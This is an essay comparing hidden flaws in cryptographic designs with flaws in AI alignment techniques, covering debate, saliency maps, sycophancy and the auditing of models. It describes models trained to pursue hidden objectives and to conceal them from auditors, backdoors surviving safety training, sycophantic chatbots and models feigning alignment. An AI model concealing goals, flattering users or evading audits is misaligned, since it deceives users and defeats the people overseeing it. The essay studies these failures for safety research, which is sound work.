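where $k$ is the number of blocks along one side of the table and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some power of $k$. For a fixed $k$, this grows much more slowly than the exponential time of earlier attacks. But the formula says little about any particular size. For illustration, suppose that the new method takes $n^{16\log_2 n}$ operations and an old one takes $2^{n/2}$. At $n=256$, the new method needs $2^{1024}$ operations and the old one only $2^{128}$. When $n$ is about a million, the new method needs $2^{6400}$ and the old one $2^{524{,}288}$.

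The real figures are similarly lopsided at $n=256$. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that attacking the smallest version of either standard would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers that launched the day before the papers came out, though some members had seen drafts two weeks earlier. It called the attack "galactic", a term for methods that are faster than the alternatives only on problems too large ever to arise. Its members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would take.

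The standards are also hard to attack with this method because they add security by increasing $k$ while the block size $n$ stays at 256, and the attack slows down sharply as $k$ grows. This wasn't clear when only the paper's title was public, and Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote then that some of the main kinds of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all." Once the paper was out, he added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with $k$ (Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

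His criticism of the choice of design was stronger. In 2022 he had asked why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for lattices with no pattern to exploit, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The November result shows that the pattern can help an attacker, which reviewers had feared but couldn't demonstrate. It doesn't prove that NIST chose badly.

The other three papers raised confidence in unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the research shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links between problems can support a design, as Rabin's proof did.

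Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG mentions in a footnote that other recent attacks, which build on a theoretical result from OpenAI, slightly reduce the time ordinary computers need to attack structured lattices. CIRG counted the findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence in their favour. I give the failed searches less weight than the proofs, since SIKE also went a decade without losing any security.

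### Why checking takes so long

By 1 December no independent human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proofs. The company had published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. Martin reports that only AI models had made that comparison. The machine-checked proof of a signature scheme in 2006 went wrong at this step.

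Lean does protect against a more ordinary kind of mistake, because it rejects any proof that contains a false step. In April 2024, for example, Yilei Chen posted a preprint, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed that a quantum computer could solve some versions of LWE in polynomial time. The claim covered unstructured lattices, though not the parameters that Kyber uses. Eight days later Chen added a note saying that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the ninth step of his algorithm, and that he didn't know how to fix it.

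In a similar case, on 31 July 2026, a preprint by Simon claimed a result about quantum computers that would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it on 15 August, according to the security company Keyfactor. Specialists settled both claims in about two weeks or less, but only because the claims were important enough for them to stop other work, which they would not do for every such claim if a hundred appeared each month.

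Cryptography Engineering calls verification the new bottleneck. Green finds that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing convincing false ones. An attack that can be run is easy to verify. For other results, he sees some hope in Lean, with the same reservation about formal statements. The quantum result is also hard to verify because the machine needed to run the attack doesn't exist. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits raised this point in an interview reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

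China's new competition for cryptographic designs, which Wang (2025) announced on NIST's mailing list, could lead to much more checking. It covers public-key systems, hash functions and block ciphers (ICCS, *Introduction to the Next Generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program*). Researchers in Finland and China have reportedly produced 556 findings on 119 proposals in two months.

The 556 findings don't give a failure rate, because a "finding" can be anything from a key-recovery attack to an unclear sentence in a specification, and a few careless proposals could account for a large share of them. Bernstein counted broken designs, so someone would have to sort the Chinese findings by his test before comparing them with his 48%.

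### What cheaper search changes

Easier search should shorten the time to discovery for flaws in new designs, but the average over all reported breaks could rise for a while. If an AI system finds a flaw in 2027 in a cipher from 1995, the recorded time to discovery will be 32 years. Anthropic expects old, little-studied ciphers to contain weaknesses of this kind. A series of such discoveries would make cryptographic flaws seem to go undetected for longer just as they were becoming easier to find.

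For designs still under review, making flaws easier to search for is almost entirely good. HAWK was broken before anyone depended on it. Green thinks AI gained this skill at the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its public-key systems. He expects AI to make more progress against public-key systems than against ciphers like AES, which are deliberately messy. Public-key systems need neat mathematical structure, and only a few people have ever studied some of the structures in use.

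When a design is already in use, it matters whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first. Suppose a flaw exists, and each year defenders have a 2% chance of finding it and attackers have a 1% chance. Over 20 years, there is about a 45% chance that somebody finds it and a 15% chance that attackers find it first. If attackers do, they can expect to exploit it for 50 years before defenders find it too, which is longer than most designs stay in use.

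If everyone's search becomes ten times as productive, somebody will almost certainly find the flaw within 20 years, and the chance that attackers find it first rises from 15% to 33%. But those attackers can expect to keep it to themselves for only five years. If only the defenders' search improves, attackers find the flaw first less than 5% of the time. These search rates are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. But the example shows why faster discovery can leave users worse off if attackers get the same tools at the same time, and why it matters who gets early access.

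Checking candidate attacks is also harder for defenders than for criminals. A criminal who gets a hundred candidates from a model can run them and keep the one that works. Defenders also have to understand the ones that don't work yet, because a partial attack may be the first warning of a full one, as it was with MD5. In the meantime, they have to decide what to tell the public.

The November papers were a small example of that last problem. Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Rumours spread, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had seen the draft, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another user worked out the title by guessing likely wordings, with help from AI models, until one gave the same hash.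 (This doesn't break the hash function, which hides an input only if nobody can guess it.) The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had also received a copy, asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

Advance notice still seems right for an attack that criminals could use, since it gives people time to prepare a fix. The case for it is weaker when the attack needs a machine that nobody has built. Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic didn't just release the paper once the rumours started.

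Repairs remain slow even when someone finds a flaw quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised users of the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also encouraged combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) notes that most uses of ML-KEM already pair it with an older algorithm, and that NIST has chosen a backup, HQC, which doesn't depend on lattices.

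Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 in response to AI-accelerated research. Chowdhary's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast transition. But only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites behind Cloudflare's network, support post-quantum encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch key agreement on their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

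We also can't yet say how often an AI search succeeds. The $100,000 for HAWK was the cost of one success, and Anthropic hasn't published a list of the schemes its models failed to break or what those attempts cost. CIRG asked AI companies which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Without that information, the AI discoveries have the same selection problem as the famous human ones.

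## How long flaws in alignment techniques have stayed hidden so far

Most alignment schemes are less than ten years old, so their flaws can't yet have stayed hidden for 17 years, as the flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol did. In the cases with clear dates, somebody described the flaw within about five years, and sometimes the designers had anticipated it. Debate between AI systems has the fullest record, partly because its designers stated exactly what it was supposed to achieve.

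### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, Alice advises someone to go to Alaska on holiday and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument stops, rather than compare everything about the two places.

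They supported the claim with a theorem about an idealised judge, a program that can do only quick calculations. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle questions that would take far too long to answer directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below $2^{1000}$. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, her figure for one half must be false too, so Bob names that half and she splits it again. After a thousand rounds only a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

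But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and counting that many primes is far beyond any real computer. Irving and colleagues said that their theorems were only analogies and that experiments would have to show whether the central claim held.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or shift the meaning of their words, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. But they had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument where some step is false and neither side can tell which.

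Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows she is wrong about some range. To say which one, he would have to factor the number, and anyone who could do that could break RSA. Alice can't find the false step either, but she can make the argument without knowing where it is.

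Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument. The physics arguments were a bigger problem because honest arguments looked much like them. Honest arguments had about 30 steps, fewer than half of them written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only conclusions the debaters have enough computing power to verify, much less than the 2018 theorem had suggested.

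The flaw took two years to find, or close to no time if an informal warning counts, since Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding in 2020 was that people could easily produce obfuscated arguments. Christiano had also helped to design debate, so the discovery came from inside the project. Testing one's own scheme is good practice, but it doesn't tell us how many outsiders were looking for flaws.

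*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant obstacle in debates where both sides could quote evidence from a text, but leaves open what would happen with harder questions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes finding a way around obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

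### Two repairs, and an error in a proof

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first repair in 2023. It lets an honest debater win, but the work required grows with the length of the full argument, which a person could in principle check step by step. The repair therefore helps only if the full argument is short enough for the debaters to work through, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones.

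In their second repair, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false step. She then picks one she thinks he has misjudged, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. A person checks the last claim. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only if she is right about their direction.

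If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she repeats this in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01.

The repair has two main assumptions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument depends on. Her argument must also be *stable*, which means that small errors in the parts can't add up to a large error in the whole. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

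$$\Pr[\text{the main answer changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Take the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it could be any of them, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the bad one, but the proof fails for certain. Here $\rho$ is 1,000.

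Stability also affects how many debates training takes. A useful signal about who is honest requires roughly $\rho^d$ debates over $d$ rounds, or about a thousand with $\rho=4$ and five rounds. If Bob instead picked one of ten claims at random in each round, he would need about 100,000. But the bound on how much computation Bob needs contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each split. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so the splits have to be small.

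If an argument isn't stable, the protocol still stops a dishonest Alice from benefiting, but an honest Alice may be unable to win. The protocol could then fail to settle some questions even though both debaters know the answer. That is safer than accepting a false answer, though a developer in a hurry might be tempted to go back to a less careful method.

The proof behind this repair also contained an error. A version dated July 2026 explains that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong, and that three people who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake. The acknowledgements also thank Lean, the proof-checking language, for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. The preprint first appeared in June 2025, so the error lasted 13 months at most, compared with 14 years for OCB2. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the people who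 found this error were interested enough in the theorem to join the project.

Even a correct theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour it describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they call the first complete test of the second repair. They trained two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long passages of text, and used stronger models as the final judge. Training produced either strategies that exploited the weaknesses of the model playing Bob or uninformative play.

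Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that the small scale of their test isn't the whole explanation. The evidence for that is thin. Before any training, the model playing Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which suggests that it was too weak for the task. They also trained the model to make accurate estimates, whereas the theory's game requires training it to beat Alice. So the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but someone who built the system relying on the proof could still have been disappointed, as users of WPA2 were.

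Time to withdrawal can't be measured for debate, because there was no deployed system to withdraw. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* found no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model. Debate's flaws have done as little harm as those in HAWK, which were found before anyone relied on the design.

### Saliency maps and human ratings

Other techniques were already widely used when researchers described their flaws. A *saliency map* colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog's face, the network seems to be using the right part of the picture.

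In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Some did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a 2014 method, hardly changed. They mostly showed the edges in the picture, which look like a sensible explanation because objects have edges.

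This flaw took about four years to find, though the test for it needs no special mathematics and anyone with a network could have run it. The maps looked right, so people had little reason to check them. Passing the test isn't strong evidence that a map is reliable, since it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still mislead.

The form of training on human ratings that AI companies adopted for chatbots dates from 2017. One of its weaknesses was visible that year, when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that raters thought the hand had grasped the object. In chatbots, this problem takes the form of *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions, and that larger models did it more. The next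 year Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced part of it to the ratings, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

Publication didn't prevent sycophancy from recurring. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

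One update was withdrawn after only three days, but nobody has withdrawn the method itself, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes as a default ingredient of many language models.

| Technique | Published | Flaw described | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | 2018 | 4 | Researchers adopted randomisation as a test for other maps |
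| Training on human ratings | 2017 | 2022 (sycophancy) | 5 | Still in general use |
| Debate | 2018 | 2020 | 2 | Repairs in 2023 and 2025 |
| Proof for the second repair of debate | 2025 | By July 2026 | About 1 | Corrected theorem |

Four cases are too few to show how long a flaw typically stays hidden, and they are the well-known ones. "Flaw described" also covers different kinds of problem. The randomisation test and the error in the proof were clear failures, but sycophancy is a matter of degree, and researchers still disagree about how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice.

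### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Experimenters who plant a flaw can measure the search for it directly, whereas dates don't show how hard anyone was looking. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), a team led from Anthropic had people search for a planted flaw. The team trained a language model to pursue high scores from the *reward models* that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their mistakes. They invented a list of such mistakes, for example a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and taught it to the model through made-up documents. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

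Four teams of researchers then investigated the model, knowing that something might be wrong but not what. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they worked out the hidden objective within days. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters. The three successful teams could also search the documents that described the supposed mistakes. A flaw that nobody intended would leave no such description in the training data.

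Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale with an automated investigator. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained one version on sample conversations that displayed it and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using both a milder and a stronger form of training, which produced 56 models.

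The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with a target and, in most trials, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
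| Chat and summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering tool meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity generally did worse than the best prompting tools. Some tools also produced good clues that the investigator ignored or misread.

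Success varied widely around these averages, depending on how the target model had been trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and after the stronger training against confession it gave almost no advantage over chatting. An accidental flaw is probably closer to this harder kind, because nobody writes thousands of documents describing it. Behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery, were easy to find just by talking to the model, which is consistent with how quickly users noticed OpenAI's update.

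The benchmark makes auditing look easier than it is in one respect, because the investigator knew there was one behaviour to find and a grader who knew the answer picked out the correct guess. Someone auditing a real model would have to check each of ten suspicions, and all ten might be wrong. The benchmark makes auditing look harder in another respect, because a company could use a stronger investigator and let it work for much longer. The results show how often a short search succeeds, and can't be used to estimate how many years a flaw would stay hidden.

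### Why the short times may mislead

The table can include only flaws that have been found, so it has the same censoring problem as the counts of broken post-quantum designs. The problem is worse here because the techniques are so new. If debate had a flaw that stayed hidden as long as the one in SIDH, researchers would find it in 2029, or in 2035 if it stayed hidden as long as the Needham–Schroeder flaw. A record compiled in 2026 would include only the flaw that took two years to find.

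The flaws found so far were also fairly visible. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, flatters its users every day, and any of them can complain. Other alignment failures might stay hidden in normal use, as flaws in cryptographic protocols do. A model might behave well in every situation its testers thought to try but badly in others.

Most tests have also used models much weaker than those the schemes are meant for. Training on human ratings, for example, works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that it fails once a model's work is far enough beyond its raters' abilities, since they can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. Testing a model whose answers people can easily check gives little information about that situation.

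The hidden-behaviour experiments had a version of this problem. Before extra training, the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built often confessed when asked. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for more capable models, which might hide their aims competently, so they trained their models not to confess. A model that had learned to hide something for its own reasons might be much harder to audit than one trained to refuse a set of prompts, but nobody has measured how much harder.

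### Whether several techniques fail together

Developers could accept that each technique has hidden flaws if the flaws were in different places. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the arithmetic. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, all ten fail together with probability

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and always fail in the same circumstances, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%. Even a small overlap loses most of the benefit of having several. If there is a 2% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is at least 2%, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

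*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, collusion between AI systems, or models that pretend to be aligned from early in their training. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current models share almost all their weaknesses:

- training on human ratings
- training on ratings from another AI system
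- training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one

All three start from the same kind of pretrained model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Combining them would therefore give less protection than combining three independent techniques.

Debate does better when combined with *representation engineering*, which finds the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. Representation engineering could miss a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering, in turn, doesn't depend on judging answers and isn't open to collusion between debaters. Both could still fail if a model learned to behave well in training but behaved differently in new situations. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI seems to avoid that problem. It is a proposed system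 that explains and predicts but doesn't act, and it would probably be much less capable than current models.

These judgements come from reasoning about the techniques, not from watching them fail, and the analysis is, by its own description, highly exploratory. It is also sometimes inconsistent. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, deception and collusion are possible problems according to the text but not according to the summary table. The table also counts likely and remote weaknesses equally.

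There is a little direct evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training, even together, could fail to remove a planted back door. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, different tools sometimes caught different behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and a habit of deferring to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first in 37 and the second in 41, so using both methods would have caught more than using either alone. But on models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the investigator's results worse. That training changed only the target, but it weakened several inspection methods at once.

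## Whether the cryptographic record carries over to alignment

Some famous cases don't quite fit the pattern of experts missing a flaw for years. Experts warned about MD5 and Dual EC long before users stopped using them, and hardly any experts had looked at WEP.

| Design | Years to discovery | Years to withdrawal | Expert review before discovery | Why the flaw lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol | 17 (12 from the 1983 threat model) | No known use | Comments on a draft, one criticism, one formal analysis | Narrow threat model |
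| WEP | About 3 | More than 5 | Almost none | No review |
| MD5 | 13 (5 to the first strong warning) | 4 to 7 | Specialists attacked it within two years | Users ignored warnings |
| Dual EC | 2 or 3 | 7 or 8 | Several experts saw the problem before NIST published the standard | Deliberate concealment, then ignored warnings |
| OCB2 | 14 | About 2 | A proof and six outside analyses of its family | Decryption violated a condition of the proof |
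| WPA2 handshake | About 14 | Repaired, not withdrawn | Two correct proofs | Narrow threat model |
| SIDH and SIKE | 11 | Never standardised | Three rounds of NIST's competition | The key theorem came from another field |
| HAWK | About 4 | Less than a day | Two rounds of a later competition | Too little search |

The causes in the last column are partly a matter of judgement. HAWK's entry, for example, is an inference from the fact that well-known tools were enough to break it. But the causes are more useful here than the years, because alignment may share only some of them.

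### The same causes in alignment

A narrow threat model is probably a worse problem in alignment than in cryptography. Since 1983 cryptographers have had a standard list of what an attacker on a network can do. Alignment researchers have no such list for an AI system, and they may have to write one for a system that detects things they miss.

The Arbital article on the AI safety mindset illustrates how easily a list like that leaves something out. A program guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder proves that it only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope", and locks the machine in a fortress. But the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. With 95 possible characters, an attacker who times the answers needs at most 1,900 different guesses, while one who doesn't might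 need $95^{20}$, a number with 40 digits. The attacker has to repeat each guess many times, because network delays blur the timing. The builder's proof was correct, but it didn't cover how long the program took to answer.

Listing known attacks is of limited help. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by someone with more than 20 years in computer security, describes testing one organisation's software every year and finding the same hole each time. The developers had blocked the exact text of the last attack, so the tester changed the text. The proper fix was to make the software treat anything a visitor typed as text to display, never as code to run. The industry needed many examples before it understood this, and the tester doubts that alignment researchers will get several real examples of each kind of failure.

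Some alignment schemes also go without outside review, as WEP did. A company can change how it trains a model without publishing the details, and then only its own staff can review the change. Debate, by contrast, has had published theorems, experiments and corrections, though mostly from a small group of researchers.

Those staff may have little reason to look hard. A reader of Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* points out that in security, breaking a widely used system brings great prestige. The page itself asks alignment researchers to show their competence in the same way, by exposing flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve the whole problem. Employers' incentives matter too, as the tester found that the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed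 a security defect without fixing it.

People in both fields have ignored warnings. Researchers described sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI still released a flattering chatbot in 2025. The forged certificate ended the delay in abandoning MD5 because the certificate authorities could not dispute it. It may be hard to produce such decisive evidence of a flaw in an alignment scheme.

Deliberately hidden flaws, like the one in Dual EC, are so far only a possibility in alignment schemes, except in experiments that plant them. They would become a serious concern if AI systems with aims of their own helped write the schemes.

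Few alignment schemes have a proof whose conditions could be violated, but lacking one is hardly an advantage, because a proof can help reviewers find flaws. Two people found the flaw in OCB2 by rereading its proof. Debate is one of the alignment schemes that do have theorems, but these assume that the debaters play well, and training may not produce debaters who do.

The Arbital article therefore recommends designs simple enough to reason about mathematically, and warns that extra parts can do harm. In 1926 the German Enigma cipher machine gained a reflector, which sent each letter through the scrambling wheels a second time but also prevented any letter from encrypting to itself, a weakness that codebreakers exploited. Developers who combine several alignment schemes could also introduce a weakness by adding a part, though the Enigma example doesn't show how likely that is.

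Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with Kani's theorem, which came from a neighbouring part of mathematics. Alignment may depend on much more distant fields. Wei Dai gives an example from philosophy in the comments under *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*. If there are objective moral truths, an AI that follows human values may be aiming at the wrong thing. If there are none, it could be disastrous to build an AI that tries to find and obey them. Dai thinks many alignment researchers take a side on such questions without noticing, for example by largely ignoring how an AI should help people think about their values. Consulting the right expert might not help, because philosophers disagree about the answers, whereas nobody disputed Kani's theorem once it had been found.

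Alignment researchers also do too little searching for flaws, and the problem is worse for them because what they need to search keeps changing. AES has been the same cipher since it became a standard in 2001. Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it has also withstood a substantial amount of private testing by the NSA. A training method may behave differently on each new model, so years of testing on old models count for less.

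AI systems could do much more of the searching for flaws. After a last message of encouragement from the researchers, Claude produced a billion tokens of output over three days while refining its attack on weakened AES, according to a comment on *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, a post on Schneier's blog. But Claude could work alone for that long partly because the goal was clear. An attack on a cipher has to recover a key, or do some stated thing faster than before.

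### What would count as a break

Dai's main argument is that alignment often has no such goal. When he was an intern at a large software company, his boss asked him to break a random number generator that someone in another department had invented for a product. The inventor had rejected the standard advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had no experience of this kind of work but quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up. Dai writes that such experiences teach everyone in cryptography how easy it is to be overconfident, which is why the field has the rule "don't roll your own crypto".

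A person with a mistaken philosophical idea about AI can keep defending it much longer than someone with a flawed cryptographic scheme can. Critics can usually show only that the idea has a strange implication, which the person can accept. Critics also have no established alternative to recommend. When one reader asked for someone to write philosophy's "standard library", the reader was told that the candidates contradict each other and at most one can be right.

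Another reader objected that cryptography would get no new algorithms if its researchers obeyed the rule. Dai had already answered this in a footnote, saying that he has nothing against new ideas but doesn't want people to be so confident in their own that they build highly consequential systems on them.

A more serious criticism was that the two fields have little in common, since every well-studied theory of ethics has known problems. Dai replied that people are overconfident in both. In philosophy, this shows in how people confidently hold positions that can't all be true. If five philosophers are each 90% sure of a different theory, and no two of the theories are compatible, at most 20% of the philosophers are right.

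One commenter denied that disagreement should always make people less sure, because they can discount intuitions that have a suspect origin. That may work in some cases, but each side can often give an equally plausible account of why the other's intuitions are suspect. Another commenter predicted that people who took Dai's advice would just go along with those around them. This seems a real danger, which cryptographers reduce by rewarding people who break schemes. Doing that is harder when people don't agree on which schemes are broken.

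Dai's contrast between the fields is right for questions about what an AI should aim at, but people can also dispute whether a cryptographic protocol has failed. Needham's defenders can say that the 1978 protocol never promised to resist dishonest users, which is much like accepting a strange implication. And some claims in alignment have a clear test. Adebayo's randomisation test showed what was wrong with some saliency maps without relying on a theory of ethics.

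Stating a proposal formally also helps. Once Hay had pointed out that AIXI would seize its own reward signal, nobody could defend it by reinterpreting the design, because anyone could check the mathematics.

A commenter on the page *Show me what you've broken* raised a different objection. The commenter wrote that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result one can hope for with a cipher, so a record of breaking things matters there, but thought that "we can say much more" in most of the rest of cryptography and in alignment. Rabin's proof shows that this is fair for cryptography. Goldreich (2006) defends this way of working in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* and finds it obvious that Koblitz and Menezes's criticisms are "utterly wrong".

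OCB2 and WPA2 show that a proof can guarantee less than people think. Even if Goldreich is right about cryptography, it's hard to see what the "much more" would be in alignment. Confidence in Rabin's scheme could rest on the difficulty of factoring, an old problem that many able people have failed to solve. Training on human ratings doesn't rest on any such problem. For now, as with ciphers, the best anyone can say for most alignment schemes is "we couldn't break it", and nobody has tried nearly as hard to break these schemes as to break AES.

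### Trying an attack first and repairing the damage afterwards

A cryptographer can try out an attack on her own computer without hurting anyone. She can also practise on an easier target, such as HAWK-256 or seven rounds of AES. Alignment researchers do something similar when they test small models or plant flaws for auditors to find, but their results are harder to interpret. Cryptographers have a fair idea of how much harder each extra round of AES makes their work, while nobody has a comparable measure of how far today's models are from one that could escape its developers' control.

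*Security Mindset*, which takes the bleakest view, argues that researchers will have to imagine most of the failures because the first real one "has a high chance of killing us". That seems too strong as a general claim. Many real failures have already happened in systems too weak to do much damage, such as the robot hand that fooled its raters. Researchers can learn from these, though some flaws may appear only in systems capable enough to hide them.

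In one respect alignment is better tested than cryptography was, because anyone can try to talk a public chatbot out of its training, and many people do. Quintin Pope, a critic of the pessimists, noted in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that ChatGPT kept to OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. WEP went nearly three years without that sort of attack. Companies could encourage more attacks with bounties, as *Security Mindset* suggests, starting small and paying more as the easy flaws run out. The tester guesses that only a few substantial programs could go a year without a payout if the bounty were a million dollars. But most people who attack chatbots want a forbidden answer, so they aren't looking for signs that the model has aims of its own and might not recognise them.

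The alignment failures seen so far have also been easier to notice than many cryptographic ones. OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users after only three days, whereas someone who knew the secret behind Dual EC could have read other people's traffic undetected for years.

A model that misbehaved only when it had a good chance of success would give no such warning. *Security Mindset* predicts "no fire alarm" and notes that the pressure to improve is weak even in ordinary security. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

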